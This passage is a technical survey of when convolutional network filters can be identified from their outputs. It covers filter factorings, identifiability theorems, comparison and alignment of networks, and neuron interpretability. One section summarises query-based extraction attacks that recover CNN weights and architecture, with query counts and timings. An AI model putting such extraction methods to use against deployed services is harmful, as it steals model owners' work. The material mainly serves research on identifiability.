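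Adding a small error e to the coefficient of xʲ moves a simple root r by about −e · rʲ / V′(r), where V′ is the derivative of the end-to-end polynomial. A root repeated m times typically moves by an amount proportional to the m-th root of e. Even well-separated roots can be sensitive. If the second entry of (1, −10, 35, −50, 24) is measured as −10.001, the root 3 moves by about 0.013 and the root 4 by about 0.011. The filter with these two roots, (1, −7, 12), then comes out as (1, −6.997, 11.978), so the error in its last weight is about 22 times the measurement error.

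A double root does little harm if both copies belong to the same layer. For example, the filters (1, −2, 1) and (1, −7, 12) give the end-to-end filter (1, −9, 27, −31, 12). Lowering its last entry by 0.0001 moves the two copies of the root 1 by about 0.004 in opposite directions. These movements almost cancel in the first filter's weights, which change by less than 0.00002, and the second filter's weights change by less than 0.0001.

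However, the noise changes the list of candidates. The exact end-to-end filter has four factorings into two width-3 filters. The lowered entry splits the double root into two real roots, which gives six factorings. A raised entry would turn the double root into a complex pair, leaving only two. When two roots are closer together than their likely errors, the investigator should therefore keep the candidates from all three cases.

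The derivatives of the end-to-end filter show which candidate filters are sensitive to measurement error. Changing two filters by small amounts d₁ and d₂ changes their convolution by about d₁ ∗ w₂ + w₁ ∗ d₂. We can write this as a matrix acting on the weight changes, whose rank should equal the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings, which is 3 for two width-2 filters. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), the smallest of the three singular values is about 1.5. For (1, −0.99) and (1, −1.01) it is 0.012, so some measurement errors grow about 87-fold in the weights. For two copies of (1, −1), the rank falls to 2.

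### Known subspaces and sparsity

Knowing something about the individual filters can rule out candidates. Suppose the end-to-end filter is (1, −9.5, 30.5, −37, 12), with roots ½, 2, 3 and 4, and the first of two width-3 filters is symmetric. The roots of a symmetric width-3 filter with nonzero end weights multiply to 1. Only ½ and 2 satisfy this, which leaves one of the six factorings, (1, −2.5, 1) followed by (1, −7, 12).

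Symmetric width-3 filters form a two-dimensional subspace, since each one is a combination of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). *Identifiability in Blind Deconvolution with Subspace or Sparsity Constraints* (Li, Lee and Bresler, 2015) studies subspace constraints like this one for circular convolution on a signal of length n. Suppose the first filter lies in a known subspace of dimension m₁ and the second in a known subspace of dimension m₂. For almost all choices of the two subspaces, every pair of nonzero filters is identifiable up to scaling if n ≥ m₁m₂. This holds because the output depends linearly on the m₁m₂ products of one coefficient from each filter, and m₁m₂ or more output values generically determine every product.

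For sparse filters, the investigator knows a list of building blocks but not which ones each filter uses. If the two filters use at most s₁ and s₂ blocks, the corresponding condition is n ≥ 2s₁s₂. The extra factor of 2 accounts for alternative filters that use different blocks.

These conditions ask for more than the number of unknowns suggests, because the two filters together have only m₁ + m₂ − 1 free numbers once we discount the scale. In a second paper, Li, Lee and Bresler (2015), in *Identifiability and Stability in Blind Deconvolution under Minimal Assumptions*, nearly close this gap. For almost all subspaces, n > m₁ + m₂ is enough to identify any one given pair, and n > 2(m₁ + m₂) is enough for all pairs at once. The same conditions hold for sparse filters, with s₁ and s₂ in place of m₁ and m₂. The smallest sufficient signal lengths are:

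| Subspace dimensions | All pairs, first paper | One given pair, second paper | All pairs, second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 and 10 | 100 | 21 | 41 |

The filters (1, −3, 2) and (1, −7, 12) have five alternatives, even though width-3 filters on a signal of length 32 form a three-dimensional subspace and 32 is well above every number in the first row. The theorems cover almost all subspaces, but not the subspace of filters that are zero outside the first three positions. Knowing only that a filter has few nonzero weights doesn't guarantee uniqueness either, as both papers note, citing Choudhary and Mitra. The conditions are useful when each filter is a mixture of a few known templates that have no special structure, but they can't be used when only the widths are known.

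The first paper also covers the case where the second filter is an equaliser, a sum of known components with unknown strengths, and each component is the only nonzero one in some band of frequencies. Within that band, the second filter's response has a known shape and one unknown strength, so the measured gains determine the first filter's gains up to a single constant. A band of ℓ frequencies therefore supplies ℓ − 1 equations for the first filter. If no strength is zero and the bands contain at least m₁ + m₂ − 1 frequencies in total, the pair is identifiable up to scaling for almost all subspaces of the first filter. When the bands divide up the whole spectrum, a signal shorter than m₁ + m₂ − 1 is not enough.

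Noise weakens these guarantees. For random subspaces and n > 2(m₁ + m₂), the second paper shows that, with high probability, the error in the products of coefficients is at most a constant times the measurement error raised to the power 1 − 2(m₁ + m₂)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. When both subspaces have dimension 3 and the signal has length 32, the power is 0.625, so reducing the measurement error 100-fold lowers the bound only about 18-fold.

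### Known supports and a stability bound

The support of a filter is the set of positions where its weights may be nonzero. *Multilinear Compressive Sensing and an Application to Convolutional Linear Networks* (Malgouyres and Landsberg, 2017) gives a test for linear networks of any depth whose filters have known supports. Every permitted weight is set to 1 and the input is an impulse. The network passes if every output value is 0 or 1.

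With supports {0, 1} and {0, 2}, the test computes (1, 1) ∗ (1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1), so the network passes. Each entry of its end-to-end filter is a single product of one weight from each layer. Two ordinary width-2 filters give (1, 1) ∗ (1, 1) = (1, 2, 1) and fail. The 2 means that two products of weights are added at the same position, so the outputs do not always determine each product. For instance, (1, 0) followed by (0, 1) gives the same end-to-end filter as (0, 1) followed by (1, 0).

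The undecimated Haar wavelet transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into coarse and fine detail, meets the condition because the filters in layer k have weights only at positions 0 and 2ᵏ. In networks with several channels, two routes from the same input also must not reach the same output position. This requirement rules out most ordinary multi-channel layers.

A network can fail the test even when its generic filters can be recovered. Malgouyres and Landsberg call a network identifiable only if every choice of weights is unique up to rescaling, so a few exceptional weights are enough to make it fail. For example, a width-3 layer with stride 2 followed by a width-2 layer has the supports {0, 1, 2} and {0, 2}, which give (1, 1, 2, 1, 1). This network fails, although its generic filters are unique up to rescaling. Two 2 × 2 image filters also fail, although generic ones are unique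 up to rescaling and exchange. Malgouyres and Landsberg conclude that the kernels used in practice do not meet their condition and that this explains why the recovered features are unstable. For image filters, that explanation applies more to special weights than to typical ones.

Passing the test brings a guarantee about noise. Consider a chain of K layers with one channel and circular boundaries. Let e be the distance from the measured end-to-end filter to the true one plus its distance to the recovered one. If every true filter has a weight of size at least ε, and e ≤ εᴷ/2, then

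distance between the two sets of filters ≤ 7 · (KS)^(1/p) · e / εᴷ⁻¹,

where S is the largest number of weights in any filter. The paper states the bound for errors in the network's whole N × N matrix and divides them by √N. That matrix contains N shifted copies of the end-to-end filter, so the division gives the error in one copy.

The distance between two networks is the p-norm of the differences in their weights, after rescaling the layers within each network so that their largest weights have the same size and choosing the signs that bring the networks closest together. The network with filters (1, 2) and (3, 1) is at distance zero from the one with filters (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), because they are equivalent rescalings. For p = ∞, the distance is the largest difference in any single weight, and the factor (KS)^(1/p) becomes 1.

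For the filters (1, −1) and (1, 0, −1), ε is 1 and K is 2. If e is 0.0001, no weight can be wrong by more than 0.0007. With two copies of (1, −1), an error of the same size moved the weights by 0.01. The bound is weak for deep networks with small weights. For five layers, each with a largest weight of 0.1, it is 70,000 times e and applies only if e is at most 0.000005.

The investigator may know only a list of possible supports. Malgouyres and Landsberg (2017), in *Stable recovery of deep linear networks under sparsity constraints*, extend the test to this case by requiring the network to pass for the union of every two candidate supports. Suppose the first filter has support {0, 1} and the second has either {0, 2} or {0, 4}. The union {0, 2, 4} gives six ones, so the network passes. If {0, 3} replaces {0, 4}, the union {0, 2, 3} gives (1, 1, 1, 2, 1) and the network fails. The stability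 bound has almost the same form as before. The theorem states no limit on the noise, but its proof relies on a result that requires one.

### What extraction studies have recovered

ReLU networks allow fewer alternative filters, because the kinks in their outputs reveal the weights that cause them. Cryptographers have tested how far this works in practice. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov on fully connected ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers.

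Later studies differ in whether the network returns raw outputs, which give the score of every class, or hard labels, which give only the name of the highest-scoring class. Liu and colleagues describe four attacks on convolutional networks, all from 2026. Two used raw outputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues recovered networks with max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small region), and Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues extended this to deeper, VGG-style networks. The other two used hard labels. Sun, Lei and colleagues covered average pooling, and a second paper by Chen, Tang and colleagues covered max pooling. All four attacks assumed a known architecture and recovered only the weights.

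These methods first find each unit's weights up to an unknown nonzero factor. A separate stage then determines the factor's sign. Each channel's positive scale and the order of the channels stay undetermined.

Liu and colleagues also recover the architecture. A unit in a convolutional layer depends on only one window of the layer's input, so its recovered weights are zero outside that window. The size of the window gives the filter's width, and the spacing between windows gives the stride. Windows cut off at the border indicate zero padding, and the number of distinct weight patterns gives the number of output channels. Max pooling adds more kinks, at inputs where two values tie for the largest. The weights recovered there are the difference between two shifted copies of one filter. The analysis works with both raw outputs and hard labels because they lead to the same patterns.

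The team tested two small networks from the earlier attacks, including a variant of LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits. Both have two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, stride 1, no padding and 2 × 2 max pooling. They recovered the architecture of every layer exactly and the weights as accurately as the original attacks had. For the smaller network with raw outputs, recovering the weights took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. The architecture phase used about 214,000 of those queries and took 17 seconds.

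They also built a network with deliberately varied settings and trained it on handwritten digits. It classified 89.3 per cent of the test set correctly. Its three convolutional layers have filter widths of 3, 5 and 3 and only one, two and three output channels. One layer has stride 2, two have zero padding, and each handles pooling differently. The team recovered all these settings from raw outputs, using 700 kinks per layer.

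The results depend on the strong assumptions that the investigator can submit any real-valued input, the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic, every activation is ReLU, and all convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones, with no skip connections. Freedom to choose the inputs matters because a unit produces a kink only where it switches between active and inactive, and some units may never switch when the inputs are ordinary non-negative images. A service that accepted only images with 256 brightness levels would also prevent the very small input changes needed to locate a kink. The experiments show that recovery can succeed on small ReLU networks under favourable conditions, but not how well it would work on large networks in ordinary use.

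### Checking a recovery claim

Anyone who claims to have recovered a network's filters is claiming both that the recovered network computes the same function as the original and that its filters match the original filters up to certain transformations, which they should specify.

Agreement on held-out inputs, which were not used in the recovery, tests the first part. The investigator should report the largest difference as well as the average. Held-out inputs from the same source as the queries can lack the same frequencies that the queries lack. An impulse is a better test for a linear network, and inputs for a ReLU network should switch as many units as possible both on and off. Even perfect agreement is no evidence for the second part, because all six factorings of (1, −10, 35, −50, 24) produce it.

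The second part requires searching for equivalent alternatives. In a linear network with short filters, listing the factorings is enough. No such list exists for deep ReLU networks, but the investigator can test for nearby alternatives. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives such a test for fully connected networks and any finite set of inputs. As long as no unit switches on or off, each output is a linear combination of products of weights along the paths through the network. Whether other nearby weights give the same outputs then depends largely on the ranks of certain matrices, which a computer can calculate. The paper derives one condition that identifiable weights must meet and a slightly stronger one that guarantees local identifiability. If the weights fail the first condition, the chosen inputs do not determine them,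 and the investigator either needs more queries or has found an ambiguity that more queries cannot resolve.

For a convolutional network, the investigator can compute the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the filter weights, as in the linear example. If the rank equals the number of weights minus the number of rescalings, and no input lies exactly on a kink, then no nearby filters give the same outputs except rescaled versions. More distant alternatives may still exist. For example, the pair (1, −3, 2) and (1, −7, 12) passes this test but has five alternatives.

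Restarting the recovery from different random weights can find solutions far from the first. Before comparing the results, the investigator should remove differences in scale, channel order and any shifts that the architecture allows. If six solutions were equally likely, ten restarts would miss any particular one with probability 16 per cent, and 25 restarts with probability 1 per cent. In practice the solutions are rarely equally likely, and if the method penalises squared weights, every restart can end at the pair with the smallest penalty.

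A planted network, whose filters the investigator already knows, tests the whole method. Liu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, in which they could compare every recovered setting with the true one. The planted network should have the same architecture as the target, and the test should use the same noise, numerical precision and query limit. Random weights make the test too easy because they avoid the exceptional cases that training may produce. It is better to plant trained filters and add difficult cases, such as two layers with nearly equal filters or a unit that never switches. The set should also include a network that other known filters reproduce, to check whether the method finds them. For example, a method that reports only one pair of width-3 filters for (1, −10, 35, −50, 24) misses at least five others.

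## Comparing and interpreting filters from different networks

An analyst who has the weight files of two networks can read the filters directly, but still has to decide which of their features are meaningful. A feature that differs between equivalent networks cannot explain the function they share, so the comparison should start with the features that all equivalent filters have in common.

### What equivalent filters have in common

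| Network | Changes that keep the outputs the same | What survives of a layer's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one channel, full-width filters | Moving any invertible kernel between layers | Only the end-to-end response |
| The same, with the smallest possible sum of squared weights | Moving all-pass kernels between layers | Power spectrum |
| Linear, one channel, short one-dimensional filters, stride 1 | Rescaling, redistributing roots | The set of all layers' roots, but not which layer has which |
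| Linear, one channel, generic short filters, either two-dimensional or with strides above one | Rescaling, sometimes reordering layers | Shape up to scale |
| Linear, several channels | Mixing hidden channels with invertible matrices | Only the end-to-end response |
| One linear layer whose outputs are squared and summed | Applying all-pass kernels | Power spectrum |
| Power activation, one channel | Rescaling by any nonzero number | Shape up to scale and sign |
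| ReLU | Reordering channels, rescaling by positive numbers | Shape and sign |
| tanh | Reordering channels, reversing signs | Shape and size, but not sign |

With an activation function and full-width filters on a circular signal, the filters can also change in a way that shifts any hidden channel but leaves the network's output the same. The table lists the known output-preserving changes for ReLU and tanh. Special weights can allow others, and there is no proof that the list is complete for deep convolutional ReLU networks.

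Many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* notes that multiplying a filter by a positive number then doesn't change the network's output, even if the next layer stays the same. Most versions also multiply each normalised channel by a learned gain, so reversing the signs of a filter and its gain together has no effect either. The size and sign of the stored filter are therefore arbitrary. The network effectively applies the stored filter multiplied by the gain and divided by the standard deviation. With ReLU, the sign of this effective filter is meaningful.

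### An average and a spike

Two of the equivalent linear networks from the length-4 example have the same second filter, (1, −1, 0, 0), and the same end-to-end filter, (1, 0, 0, −1). The first filter is (1, 1, 1, 0) in network A, which looks like an average, and (0, 0, 0, −1) in network B, which looks like a spike.

The first filters in the two files, one an average and the other a spike, differ only in their gain at frequency 0, which the second layer blocks. An analyst who opens only file A might call its first layer a blur detector. The name is a fair description of the arithmetic, since the layer adds three neighbouring values, but it wrongly suggests that the network relies on a blurred signal.

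First-layer filters that give the same network can also differ at frequencies the second layer uses, because an all-pass kernel can shift phases in the first layer and its inverse can undo the shift in the second.

The end-to-end description avoids this problem because it is true of A, B and every other equivalent network. Each output is the input value at that position minus the next one, with positions wrapping round. A few inputs are enough to check this. The gains have sizes 0, 1.41, 2 and 1.41, so the network blocks constant signals and amplifies alternating ones most, which is the opposite of blurring.

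Knowing how the network was trained can support a claim about a single layer. If training had reached the smallest sum of squared weights for this function, both layers would block frequency 0. Every filter's weights would add up to zero, so none of the filters could compute an average.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show that two-layer, fully connected linear networks can also compute the same function with different hidden values. They derive a formula for all the weights that fit a dataset as well as possible, and show that the hidden values can be almost arbitrary. In one example, they choose weights so that the hidden values of the training items, plotted as points, outline an elephant.

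Researchers often compare networks by the dot products between their hidden vectors for different inputs. Braun and colleagues show that these dot products can also vary widely between networks with the same function. When the sum of squared weights is as small as possible, however, the training data determine the dot products, and the hidden vectors are unique up to rotation and reflection. Robustness to noise in the weights also restricts the hidden vectors in this way, but low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not.

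### Aligning two networks

For networks with activation functions, the analyst can compare individual filters after removing the differences that do not affect the outputs:

1. Put both networks in the same form. Use one convention for convolution and combine batch normalisation with the filters. Then remove what Shahverdi and colleagues, in their paper on equivariant networks, call inactive and redundant units. For example, two ReLU channels without biases whose first-layer filters are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and whose second-layer filters are u and v, act as a single channel with the filters (1, 2) and u + 2v.
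2. Remove scale. For ReLU and power activations, divide each filter and its bias by the filter's norm. To compensate, multiply the next layer's filters for that channel by the norm, or by its r-th power if the activation is tʳ. Skip this step for tanh, because the size of the weights affects the function.
3. Allow for sign. For tanh and power activations, compare each pair of filters with both signs. Reversing a filter also reverses the next layer's filters for that channel if the activation is odd. Skip this step for ReLU.
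4. Align shifts. This is legitimate for full-width filters on circular signals and for filters with enough zeros at their edges. Each channel can have its own shift, which the next layer must undo. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter with nonzero edges has no such freedom.
5. Match channels. Compute the distance between every filter in one network and every filter in the other, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance. Standard algorithms find it in a time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. Put the next layer's input channels in the same order.
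6. Record the distance and repeat the steps for the next layer. Matching first layers are not enough to show that two networks are equivalent.

The choice of steps can change the result considerably. Take two networks with one input channel and two hidden channels. The first-layer filters are (3, 4) and (−4, 3) in one network, and (−7, 24) and (−24, −7) in the other. The distance below is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matched filters. Every filter is scaled to norm 1 except in the tanh row, which uses the original weights.

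| Activation | Allowed changes | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible mixing of channels | 0 |
| Squaring | Reordering, nonzero rescaling | 0.89 |
| ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | 1.26 |
| tanh | Reordering, sign reversal | 30 |

If the analyst allowed rotations when comparing the ReLU networks, their first layers would appear identical. But no nonzero second-layer filters could make the two networks agree, because their outputs have kinks in different places. For the linear networks, the distance of 0 is uninformative because almost every pair of such first layers has distance 0. Any two width-2 filters that are not multiples of each other can be mixed into any other two. The analyst therefore needs to compare linear networks with several channels by their end-to-end responses.

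Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, study distances of this type, which measure the difference that remains after the best allowed alignment. They prove that such a distance is a true metric if the alignments preserve lengths and form a group. Two networks that are both close to a third are then also close to each other. Rescaling does not preserve lengths, so the analyst has to remove scale before matching channels.

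### Comparing responses instead of weights

Most studies compare how channels respond to a set of inputs, which also works when the filters have different sizes. But the result depends on the inputs. Two filters that differ only at frequencies missing from the inputs will appear identical.

When comparing convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues allow any rotation or reflection of the channels, together with one circular shift of the whole image. The best shift in their experiments was usually close to zero, so they recommend leaving shifts out to save computation. This alignment suits a study of what information a layer contains, but not a test of whether two ReLU networks are equivalent. It allows channels to be mixed in ways that can change what a ReLU network computes, and with full-width filters it misses equivalences in which each channel shifts separately.

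Comparisons that ignore the image structure are even worse because they treat an image layer and a version with scrambled pixels as the same. They also need more data. On CIFAR-10, the distance measured this way was still rising after all 10,000 test images.

The metric property matters in practice too. A common measure based on average correlations, applied to the networks' first layers, violated the triangle inequality for about 10 per cent of 100,000 pairs of networks. Taking the arccosine of the average correlation fixes this.

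Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested how far the changes that ReLU permits explain the differences between separately trained networks. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer and trained only that layer. They used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

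When the connecting layer could mix channels freely, the joined networks were almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and positively rescale channels, they lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the tested layers. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between the separately trained networks. The remaining difference does not conflict with the uniqueness theorems, because the networks learned the same task but did not compute exactly the same function.

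Godfrey and colleagues also compared responses directly, by normalising each channel and then finding the best reordering of the channels. A perfect match scores 1, and channels with orthogonal responses score 0.29. The similarity was 0.62 at layer 3 and 0.44 at layer 10. Allowing rotations raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.51.

If the networks have different numbers of channels, one-to-one matching is impossible. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give all channels in a network equal weight and let each channel divide its weight among several partners. Pairing each channel with its most similar partner can mislead, because a wide network then appears similar to almost any other. In their example, two uncorrelated networks each match a third, wider network perfectly. Soft matching avoids this, but a network with three copies of one channel and one of another can still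 appear to differ from an equivalent network without duplicates. This is another reason to merge redundant channels first. Khosla and Williams find that the responses of single units match across networks better than chance, even in deep layers.

### Whether single channels carry meaning

The activation function provides one argument for interpreting single channels. ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the next layer cannot undo a mixing of channels. Godfrey and colleagues prove that if a finite set of directions is preserved by every change ReLU permits, each direction in it must correspond to a single channel, up to sign. For example, rescaling the first of two channels turns the direction (1, 1) into (λ, 1), which is a different direction for every λ. By contrast, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes activations that rescale the whole hidden vector according to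 its length. These activations permit any rotation, so they do not single out any channel.

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether this matters for interpretation. They rotated the channels of three image classifiers and counted how many matched a concept from a fixed list. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number fell as the rotation increased. It did not fall in a version of ResNet-50 without ReLU at the tested layer, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which has no activation there either. This supports the argument, although the two networks without the activation had far fewer matching channels before rotation.

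The task may be another reason that particular channels recur. Image networks and the visual cortex both develop units that respond to stripes of a specific orientation, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the demands of a task favour such units.

But a unique filter may not have a meaning people can recognise. The filters of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with random weights are generally as unique as those of a trained network, though they represent nothing learned. In the image classifier InceptionV1, ReLU activations single out individual channels, yet early researchers could interpret almost none of the units in the last layer. In October 2026, Cammarata reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that 99 to 100 per cent of those units were easy to interpret after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. The presence of ReLU cannot explain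 that difference.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. Their MLP layers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so they are convolutions with filters of width 1, and their hidden units, called neurons, correspond to channels. Because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split hidden values into simpler features. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

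Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while about 7 per cent have two related jobs. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well written descriptions of neurons predict what activates them. A second model that read a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They also removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the original model's expert layers, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

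inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction of a large model may therefore involve a very large number of them. This study did not test the 90 per cent estimate.

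A neuron's effect on the output can also show what it does more clearly than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both contexts, it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

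The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested practical uses of selected neurons. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Even a well-chosen direction may have more than one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the hidden values. So although an analyst can remove the scale of a ReLU filter when comparing weights, they should not assume that a channel means the same thing whatever the size of its response.

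A useful label should let an analyst predict both when a channel responds and how the output changes when that response is altered. Running the same tests on randomly mixed channels and on an untrained network shows how well a label could do by chance. In network A, the label "adds three neighbouring values" correctly gives every hidden value. But removing the average of the hidden signal, the only part that distinguishes this filter from the spike in network B, does not change the output.
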